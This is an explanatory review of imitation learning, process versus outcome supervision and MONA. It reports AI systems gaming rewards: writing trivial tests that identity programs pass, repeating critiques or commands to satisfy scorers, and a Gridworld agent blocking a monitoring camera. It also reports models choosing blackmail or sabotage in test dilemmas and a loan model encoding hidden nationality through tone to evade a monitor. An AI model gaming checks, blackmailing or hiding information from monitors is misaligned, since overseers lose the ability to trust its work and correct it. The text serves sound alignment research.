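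The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the machine's skills carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was not the one they intended. The reward was correct, but in the training levels reaching the coin always meant running right, and running right was probably easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

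In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained a machine to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because the training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that led a machine to seek the coin in its new position without new information about rewards, although the machine continued learning on levels where the coin had moved.

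One experiment by Shah and colleagues connects this failure directly to imitation. A simulated agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it had a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe the repeated penalties it received, and did worse than if it had stood still.

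The agent was rewarded only for results, but it learned to imitate because copying had always been a good way to get them. In contrast, most people who watched the unskilled player in Najar's experiment seem not to have imitated at all. They had their own results to learn from and saw some poor demonstrations from the start, whereas the agent had only had a reliable partner.

### Fine-tuning language models

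Developers often adapt a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers. This is behavioural cloning, where each action is the next piece of text. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how well what a model learns through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) carries over to new rules. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model gave directions through city streets, using compass points in training and left and right in the test.

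Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent on the text version of the card game, and from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent on the text version of the navigation task. Further fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 3.4 and 1.3 per cent respectively. However, the models had already had some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning began, and Chu and colleagues found that this helped them produce answers in a format a program could score.

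Later papers question whether fine-tuning itself was to blame. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) returned to the card game and added a box-pushing puzzle. It points out that when the instructions never vary during training, a model can do well without using them. Fine-tuned models followed unfamiliar rules much better when the training instructions varied. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also helped with harder problems, and models trained with both changes matched or beat those trained with reinforcement learning.

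*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that reinforcement learning largely restored abilities that an earlier round of fine-tuning had damaged, but could not fully restore them when the damage was severe.

The training examples in the original card game had the same weakness as the CoinRun levels. They were consistent with both "follow the stated rule" and "count every face card as 10". Varied examples can show an imitator the difference too, but whoever designs them has to know what to vary.

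### Copying the form of reasoning

Many fine-tuning examples contain long passages of reasoning before the answer. A model trained on them could be learning the reasoning itself or only its general form.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 17,000 such examples. Its score on a difficult mathematics contest rose by 40 percentage points to 56.7 per cent. Training on reasoning that led to wrong answers reduced accuracy by only 3.2 per cent, but training on reasoning with shuffled or deleted steps reduced it much more.

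The model learned a good deal from how the example solutions were organised, even when their answers were wrong. A long solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. The model had probably learned much of the mathematics already, and the examples showed it how to work through a problem at length.

Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using examples that recorded each step of a standard search method. For some models, they paired each solution with the record from a different maze, so the record could not explain the solution. These models did about as well as those trained on the correct records, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even models trained on correct records sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

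Both results suggest that copied reasoning can help because of something other than its content. The result from Stechly and colleagues also shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound. But they used small models trained on one narrow task, so their result does not establish that a large language model's written reasoning is irrelevant to its answers.

### Teaching Claude why

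The examples in those studies had right answers that a program could check. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of example best teaches a model to behave well. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time.

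The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples in which the AI more often explained its ethical reasons for declining. These reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1 per cent.

In another set of examples, which looked much less like the test, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these conversations worked about as well as roughly 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

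| Training examples | Unethical choices in the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with a larger set | About 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice also led to better behaviour on a broader set of tests than the examples resembling the dilemmas did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

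All the models in the table learned by copying text, and their results differed because of what that text contained. The results therefore don't show that emulation works better than imitation. The closest human parallel is the basket makers and toolmakers who benefited from spoken advice.

The experiment also does not establish that the reasons themselves made the difference. The most important step in producing the advice was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent. Rewriting may have improved the judgement, tone and detail of the responses as well as their reasoning. Attaching well-written reasons to the wrong dilemmas, much as Stechly and colleagues attached records to the wrong mazes, would help separate these possibilities.

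Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. More varied training also helped, as it had in CoinRun. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary training conversations improved behaviour, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

The researchers caution that they tested a limited set of situations, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and do not fully understand why some methods worked. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

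### Borrowing from animal research

*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) reviews studies of how animals learn about causes and proposes a common framework for animals and machines. One of the experiments it describes is closely relevant to the brake light example.

In that experiment, rats learned that a light came before both a noise and some food. When they later heard the noise by itself, they searched for food, but they searched less if they had caused the noise by pressing a lever. They seemed not to treat a noise they had caused as evidence that the light had come on. The confused car does not make this distinction, because it brakes in response to a light that its own braking switches on.

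The review also describes a task in which an animal must push food out of a transparent tube without dropping it into a trap. Capuchin monkeys generally struggled, and the few that succeeded needed many attempts. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end of the tube almost immediately, although researchers disagree about whether those chimpanzees understood the trap.

These experiments are a useful source of tests for machines, but they involve animals learning from their own actions, so they can't be used to determine whether a machine that learns from a demonstrator copies the way an ape or a child would. Torresan and Baltieri also caution that evidence of animals reasoning about their own interventions is limited and controversial.

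*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested overimitation in language models more directly. A small model joined two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The other two followed an arbitrary rule that the newcomer hadn't been told, such as including a smiley face in every message, and replied "No response" if the newcomer broke it. In some versions, the other models also had personal habits, such as writing entirely in lower case, that didn't affect whether anyone replied.

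The newcomer could not reliably learn the rule from a record of past discussions alone, so the researchers added a second model that studied earlier conversations and then edited the newcomer's messages. This helped, but the edited messages also copied the other models' habits, and the systems that followed the rule best tended to copy the most habits. One system correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning symbol, but it also listed a star and two particular words as requirements.

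Wynn and colleagues next limited messages to 200 words and gave the other models long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for an answer. Nearly all the systems then did worse at both answering questions and following the rule. The researchers contrast this with Keupp's finding that children copy less when a useless step has a drawback, and conclude that language models imitate without identifying which behaviours a group enforces.

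The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. One version of the editing model had instructions to make each message "consistent with the communication patterns" in earlier conversations. The habits were part of those patterns, so the model would be expected to copy them. Two other versions also used information about which messages had met with refusal. They copied fewer habits but still copied some, which is better evidence of a real weakness.

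The newcomer was also more like a child with an opaque box than one with a clear box, because it could not see why the others replied. But it had some useful evidence, because a habit is probably unnecessary if only one of the two models has it and they still talk to each other. Buchsbaum's preschoolers used similar evidence when they left out an action that had varied without stopping the music.

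No children took part in this experiment, and the children in Keupp's study faced a different task, in which copying had a different kind of drawback. To compare the two more fairly, researchers could give children and language models the same mixture of enforced rules and personal habits, then count how often each group copied the habits before and after copying put them at a disadvantage.

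## Rewarding an AI system's steps rather than its answers

Process-based supervision requires grading a system's steps, but the system writes too many during training for people to grade them all by hand. Developers therefore train a second model, called a process reward model, to grade them. An outcome reward model instead scores a whole solution only on whether it reaches the right answer.

### A right answer from two mistakes

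Suppose a shop has four boxes of six pencils and sells ten pencils. A language model has to work out how many are left. The table shows three solutions it might write, with made-up scores from a process reward model. Each score estimates the chance that the step is correct, given the steps before it.

| Solution | First step (score) | Second step (score) | Final answer | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
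| A | 4 × 6 = 24 (0.98) | 24 − 10 = 14 (0.97) | Right | 0.95 |
| B | 4 × 6 = 26 (0.03) | 26 − 10 = 14 (0.10) | Right | 0.003 |
| C | 4 × 6 = 24 (0.98) | 24 − 10 = 15 (0.05) | Wrong | 0.05 |

In solution B, the first step comes out 2 too high and the second 2 too low, so the mistakes cancel. A check of the final answer gives A and B full marks and C nothing. Training on that check makes the model more likely to write 4 × 6 = 26, and less likely to write the correct first step in C. The step scores instead penalize the steps that are wrong.

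In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues report a model that correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in its working that there are "2 days in a day". *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a related problem on science benchmarks, where models sometimes guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it. The researchers suspect that rewards for final answers encourage this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation, but they have not tested this by training models.

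### Turning step scores into decisions

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores. Multiplying them gives the estimated chance that every step is correct. Taking the lowest score means judging a solution by its weakest step. Averaging is riskier, because C would get about 0.5 despite its wrong answer. *The Critical Horizon* gives a starker example, in which a system that gets 99 per cent of its steps right averages 99 correct steps out of 100 but gets all 100 right only about 37 per cent of the time.

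In training, the reward for step *t* can be the logarithm of its score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes:

r(t) = log q(step t is correct)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so one bad step greatly lowers a solution's score, however many good steps surround it. Multiplying also favours short solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step solution gets 0.77 and a twenty-step solution gets 0.36, even if both are flawless.

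The simplest way to use these scores is to have the system write many solutions to a problem and submit the one with the highest score. To take agreement into account as well, Uesato and colleagues added up the scores of all the solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

Developers can also use the scores to train the system. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses and then trains on the best one as if it were a human example. Uesato and colleagues applied the same idea to single steps. Their model wrote 96 candidates for the next step and continued from the one with the highest score, and they then fine-tuned the model on the finished solutions. This is behavioural cloning in which the model produces its own demonstrations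 and the scores determine which steps it copies. In other forms of reinforcement learning, the scores directly raise or lower the probability of each step.

### Where step labels come from

A process reward model has to learn from steps that someone or something has labelled. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in each solution, then labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. This gave them 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

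Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to generate them automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several, including Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 9 of 10 attempts succeed after the step 4 × 6 = 24, that step gets 0.9. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a scorer to predict these fractions directly. Labeling this way replaces human work with a lot of computation, since ten attempts from each of eight steps means 80 continuations for one solution.

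*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids the repeated attempts. It trains a model to estimate, from a partial solution, the chance of reaching the right answer. If the estimate drops too far after a step, the method labels that step a mistake. Other developers use a stronger model to judge the steps. *LeanPRM* takes labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that scores proofs written in ordinary language.

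### Three meanings of a good step

These labels do not all measure the same thing. A step can be good because it is valid, because it raises the chance of a right answer, or because it looks like something a person would write. The pencil problem shows how a step can meet one of these standards and fail another.

| Step | Valid? | Raises the chance of a right answer? | Looks like a typical human solution? |
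|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 6 = 24" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Selling 10 empties one box and leaves 2 in another, so 2 + 12 remain" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "24 is an even number" | Yes | No | No |
| "I guess that 14 remain" | No | Yes | No |
| "4 × 6 = 28", as a careless pupil might write | No | No | Yes |

Scoring steps resembles imitation only when the score measures similarity to a human solution. A scorer that compares each step with a reference solution would give the method in the second row a lower score because nobody demonstrated it, while a scorer that checks validity or the chance of success can give it full marks.

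Human labels mostly reflect whether a step is valid, but they can also reflect whether it leads toward the solution. Uesato and colleagues told annotators that a major mistake was either a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. Labels from repeated attempts reflect only the chance of success. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model may still reach the right answer after a wrong step.

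The difference matters when the task is to find mistakes. Fan and colleagues report scores on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. A model trained on Math-Shepherd labels scored 28.9 out of 100, while one built on the same base model but trained on human labels scored 56.5. The two models also learned from different solutions, so the meaning of the labels may not explain the whole gap.

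In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used a reward closer to imitation. They trained a language model with half a billion parameters on school maths problems and rewarded each step whose calculation matched one in a human solution. The model got 63.7 per cent of the test questions right, compared with 53.8 per cent for a model rewarded only for its final answers.

The reasoning of the model rewarded for steps was not as good as its answers. In a closer look at 45 questions, 22 per cent of its solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for the model rewarded for answers, although the paper's abstract says that rewarding steps made the reasoning more valid. The step-rewarded model tended to write long, repetitive solutions, probably because each matching step earned credit on its own. The human solutions usually end with the answer, so the step reward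 also gave the model some information about outcomes.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter model and school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often people found at least one mistake in the reasoning.

| Training | Method of choosing an answer | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
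|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Copying, then training on the best-scoring steps | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

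Rewarding an AI system for right answers produced nearly as many right answers as training it to copy human solutions, and required only a few tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But the reasoning behind the answers was wrong more often when the system was rewarded only for right answers.

In the first four rows, the "process-based" method was behavioural cloning, and nobody graded the model's own steps. Much of the evidence that process supervision improves reasoning therefore comes from copying demonstrations. The reasoning figures are also rough, because they come from only 200 problems per model and raters often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both raters saw gives 2.1 per cent for the third row and 0.6 per cent for the fourth, while counting mistakes that either rater saw gives 22.8 and 8.3 per cent.

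Surprisingly, the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but only 77 per cent of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When they started from a model that had seen only five worked examples and trained it on solutions the reward model scored highly, the rate of flawed reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

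Neither kind of supervision clearly helped more with unfamiliar problems. On harder questions from another dataset, all the models got between 60 and 70 per cent wrong.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released in 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder competition problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were technically valid but unhelpful or misleading. To get more from each label, the researchers favoured solutions for labelling that had wrong answers but were rated highly by their current scorer.

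A model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a scorer picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the figures were 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 per cent, so in this study the process reward model's advantage carried over to new material.

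The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which the scorers differed only in their labels. The process reward model again did better, but the labels in this comparison came from the large process reward model rather than from people.

Lightman and colleagues used the scorer only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They judged the chosen solutions by their final answers alone, and they did not test whether a scorer stays accurate once a system is trained to get high scores from it.

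Many developers have since trained reasoning models on outcomes instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned mainly from rewards for right answers, with no process reward model. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained to copy R1's solutions, answered 83.9 per cent of Lightman's 500 problems correctly on a single attempt. This shows that strong results in maths don't require step labels, but it doesn't prove that outcome rewards are better, because the underlying models were different.

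### When step labels help learning

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the gain in learning speed from marking every step, rather than only the answer, can be small. They consider a fixed collection of recorded solutions, each with a total score but no step marks, and look for step rewards that add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. This can work because solutions overlap. If two solutions reach the same point by different routes and continue equally well, any difference in their totals must come from the earlier steps.

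Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, the error in estimating how well a new policy would do is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log|R| / n)

H is the number of steps, *n* is the number of recorded solutions and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage, or how much more often the new policy takes any particular step than the recorded one did. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many solutions to keep the same guarantee. This is a substantial increase, but far less than the exponential growth researchers had feared.

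The guarantee is weaker for language models. A model's situation at each step includes all the text so far, so two solutions rarely pass through the same situation. In discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C can then become as large as the equivalent measure for whole solutions, which may grow exponentially with length. Their result also applies only to data collected in advance, not to a system that keeps learning from its own new attempts.

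*The Critical Horizon* analyses the case where step labels become necessary. A good early step can be followed by a mistake, and a later step can repair a bad one, so the final answer carries less and less information about a step the earlier it comes. If each later step preserves a fraction η of this information, the farthest step that a learner can judge from final answers is roughly this many steps from the end:

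log(n × Δ²) / log(1/η)

Here Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 solutions, a signal strength of 0.2 and η at 0.85, the limit is about 47 steps. Doubling the number of solutions adds only about four steps. With η at 0.90, the limit is 72. Beyond the limit, the number of solutions required grows exponentially, so a long task needs some checks along the way. The checks don't have to cover every step. If all steps lose information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks work best.

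This is consistent with Jia and colleagues, because *The Critical Horizon* covers tasks where C grows exponentially with the number of steps. Step labels matter most when a task is long and its solutions have little in common.

Neither theory covers mistakes that cancel out, as they do in solution B. Jia and colleagues assume that the total score is the sum of the true step rewards, and *The Critical Horizon* assumes that an answer is right only if every step is. We can therefore use the theories to work out how much data a system needs to learn to succeed, but not whether its reasoning will be sound when wrong steps can also lead to a right answer.

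### Step rewards that keep the best outcome best

Adding step rewards can change what a system learns to do. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly at the start and a 70 per cent chance after a useful first step. An overseer could base each step's reward on the chance of a correct answer after that step or on how much the step changes that chance.

Rewarding the level encourages padding. A short solution that takes the useful step and gets the right answer earns 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. A solution that takes the same step, adds ten pointless lines and gets the answer wrong earns 11 × 0.7 + 0 = 7.7. If the overseer rewards changes instead, pointless lines earn nothing, so the short solution earns 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the padded one earns 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The total is always the final result minus the starting chance, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

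Researchers call the chance of success after a step the Q-function, and the change in that chance the advantage function. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding the advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever policy the overseer uses to estimate the chances. Rewarding the Q-function can fail badly. In their example, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the available reward, even though the number of steps is fixed, which rules out padding. Developers run this risk when they label steps by how often repeated attempts succeed and add up the labels as rewards, because those labels estimate the Q-function.

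In October 2026, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, stated exactly when step rewards are safe in this sense. For every possible history *h* of what has happened so far:

A_step(h) ⊆ A_outcome(h)

A_step(*h*) is the set of actions that lead to the highest total step reward from that point on, and A_outcome(*h*) is the set of actions that lead to the best expected outcome. Every action in the first set must also be in the second. This condition comes close to restating the question, but it shows that developers need to check cumulative rewards, not just each step's score. For example, an agent rewarded for each informative web search may keep searching after it knows enough to answer.

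Wu and colleagues tested this with models that had to choose between consulting tools, which had a cost, and answering. Models trained on step rewards made different decisions from models trained on outcomes. When the researchers brought the step rewards closer to what was best for the outcome, the models' decisions shifted that way too.

A step reward that meets this condition also has every fault of the outcome measure. If only the final answer counts, solution B remains as good as solution A. Developers who distrust the outcome measure may want step rewards to override it. Stuhlmüller and Byun propose this when they recommend approving steps as a safety measure.

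### How systems game a step scorer

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for leaving out a process reward model. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a system will learn to exploit the reward model, so developers have to keep retraining that model, which takes computing power and complicates the training. DeepSeek's researchers found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

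Other researchers have documented this kind of reward hacking. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned a process reward when its critiques of other answers matched human critiques. Late in training it began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that when a judge looks for repeated attempts at a fix, a coding agent can satisfy it by running the same test command several times.

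When Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained models directly on combined step scores in *VeriGate* (2026), the scores rose but the number of right answers stayed flat. The scorer was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions. Models can also misjudge their own work. In *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025), R1 accepted 39 of its own 64 solutions to a difficult contest problem, but only 10 of the 39 were right.

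The damage from a bad step scorer is usually hard to measure because researchers have no perfect scorer to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Gandhudi, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can list every sufficient reason for a decision and so mark a model's stated reasons exactly. Gandhudi trained models using scorers with various built-in flaws and measured their true performance with the exact scorer. Overly generous scorers did more damage than overly strict ones, although repeat experiments could not establish how much more. This is likely because a generous error encourages the system to repeat a bad step, whereas a strict error only withholds reward from a good one.

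One response is to replace learned scorers with fixed rules. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the weakness that developers avoided by checking answers with a program, and proposes checking steps with a program too. Fixed rules suit steps with a strict format. They are harder to apply to an agent, whose actions often can't be judged until later, or to a system that answers questions from documents. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that each step in such a system must both follow logically and match what the documents say.

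### Combining steps and answers

The simplest combination is a weighted average:

reward = λ × share of steps that are correct + (1 − λ) × 1 if the answer is right

In the pencil problem, solution A gets a reward of 1 whatever the value of λ. Solution B has no correct steps but the right answer, so it gets 1 − λ. Solution C has one correct step out of two and a wrong answer, so it gets λ/2. The system therefore learns to prefer C to B only if λ is above two-thirds.

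Palandye and colleagues tried three weights, judging steps by whether they matched the human solution. Accuracy was 61.1 per cent with λ at 0.9, 57.4 per cent at 0.5 and 49.3 per cent at 0.1. None beat step rewards alone, and the lowest weight did worse than rewarding answers alone. But the model with λ at 0.9 had the highest rate of valid reasoning, 60 per cent, among the trained models they examined closely, so a small reward for right answers may have reduced the rambling that step rewards alone produced.

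Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when answers provide no information. In a common training method called GRPO, a model writes a group of solutions to each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. If every solution fails, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem per attempt will fail eight times out of eight about two-thirds of the time. Before training, all the attempts failed on 46 per cent of problems in one dataset and 83 per cent in a harder one.

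Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, does not use the step scorer when some solutions pass and others fail. When all of them fail, it adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then compares this total with the average for the group. They report that average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose by about 20 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 per cent for one with 7 billion.

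Comparing solutions within a group also makes the scorer harder to exploit, because a trick that raises every total equally gives no solution an advantage, though one that raises only some totals still works. VeriGate also does not stop training from reinforcing both of solution B's wrong steps when B passes the answer check and the rest of the group fails.

*Lean4AgenticRL* adds a different safeguard. Simple programs check each step for suspicious behaviour, such as repeating a command or running one that does nothing, and score the step −1 if they find any and 0 otherwise. Since these checks never add to the reward, a system cannot earn anything by satisfying them, though it can still look for tricks that they don't cover.

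Fan and colleagues use outcomes to train the step judge. Their model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step and predicts whether the answer is right. They reward only the prediction, but checking the steps carefully tends to improve it. Trained on 3,200 labelled solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the older model trained on human step labels and 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct, which had no special training for the task.

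The improvement was smaller for agents that use tools, where the same model found the first error in 49.1 per cent of cases, up from 43.7 per cent before training. Fan and colleagues show mathematically why the method depends on a close link between steps and outcomes. If the steps don't largely determine the result, a judge can predict the result without learning much about the steps. Solution B breaks this link, so a judge that spots both mistakes and therefore predicts that the answer is wrong loses its reward.

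## Approving steps to prevent gamed outcomes

Supervising steps can help a system find more right answers, but some researchers recommend it because they expect a capable enough system trained on outcomes to learn to fake them. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this argument in their 2022 essay for Ought, and other researchers have since tested a training method based on a similar idea.

### The case for judging steps in advance

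People often trust a plan before they can see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, even though they had no record of similar telescopes. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that we will need to trust AI systems in this way on tasks whose results arrive too late to train on.

Developers cannot train AI to forecast a vaccine's effects over several decades by rewarding accurate forecasts, because they cannot wait that long to learn which forecasts were accurate. Results arrive much sooner when the task is to keep people watching videos or to persuade them in a short conversation. Training on results alone would therefore tend to improve AI's persuasion sooner than its long-range planning.

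Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry about gaming. Developers cannot specify everything they want, so they train on a measure that only partly distinguishes good results from those that merely seem good. A capable system may find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the work. If developers never train on such a measure, training does not reward the system for gaming it.

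One proposal is to divide a long task into short ones that a person can demonstrate or grade. For example, to find out whether a patient should take iron supplements, a system might search for studies, keep the randomised trials on similar patients and summarise what they found. A person can judge each of these steps without waiting to see whether the supplements improve anyone's health.

However, a system can also game approval by learning to propose steps that look better than they are. The argument for approving steps therefore holds only if overseers can judge a single step more reliably than a long plan, or if a misleading step does less harm than a misleading plan.

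Developers may also find it hard to keep to this approach. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that training a whole system on one final score almost always improves that score, and that systems trained this way replaced ones built from understandable parts in vision and language. They suggest that a process-based system could reject changes that would make its parts harder to understand. A reader of the essay doubted that anyone running such a system would keep that rule under pressure for better results, and thought understandable parts were more likely to survive if developers could reuse them easily.

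### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method for overseers who cannot tell when a system is cheating. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system learns from one step at a time, and the overseer considers the later consequences of each step when deciding whether to approve it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step *i* gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow, up to the last step T:

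r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

Under MONA, an action *a* in situation *s* gets credit only for

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this forecast without seeing how things turn out.

Step rewards alone do not have this effect. VeriGate, for example, credits a step with the scores of the steps after it, so a system could learn to take an early step that makes later ones easier to score well on. MONA removes this incentive. In a post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say it assumes that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans, and that cheating within one step is usually less dangerous than cheating across several. Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument needs the same two assumptions.

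In Camera Dropbox, the simplest of the three test environments, an agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. The researchers want it to deliver only one box, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the round when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

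Suppose the intended route takes 6 moves and the cheating route takes 20. The intended route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points and the cheating route earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours cheating.

Under MONA, the first push towards the camera gets no credit for the second box. Every move loses the agent 0.01 points, so only the forecasts differ between moves. The researchers based the forecasts on how well an agent that delivers one box properly would do from each position. A useful first move leaves 5 moves to go, for a forecast of 0.95, while a push towards the camera might leave 7, for a forecast of 0.93. The agent therefore makes the useful move, even though no penalty involves the camera.

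### Weak tests and hidden nationalities

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate good forecasts because they knew the right solution. The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and much cruder approval. In both of those, they gave the MONA agent and the ordinary agent the same rewards. The only difference was whether rewards for the second step also counted towards the first.

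In one environment, the model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent had learned to exploit this. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

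The ordinary agent scored higher on the tests it had written, but the MONA agent scored higher on good held-out tests. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement in training.

In the other environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary.

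Right decisions earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this. The ordinary agent scored higher, although it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, which meant the right answer was to accept, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When it described her as English, the summary warned that her margin needed careful consideration.

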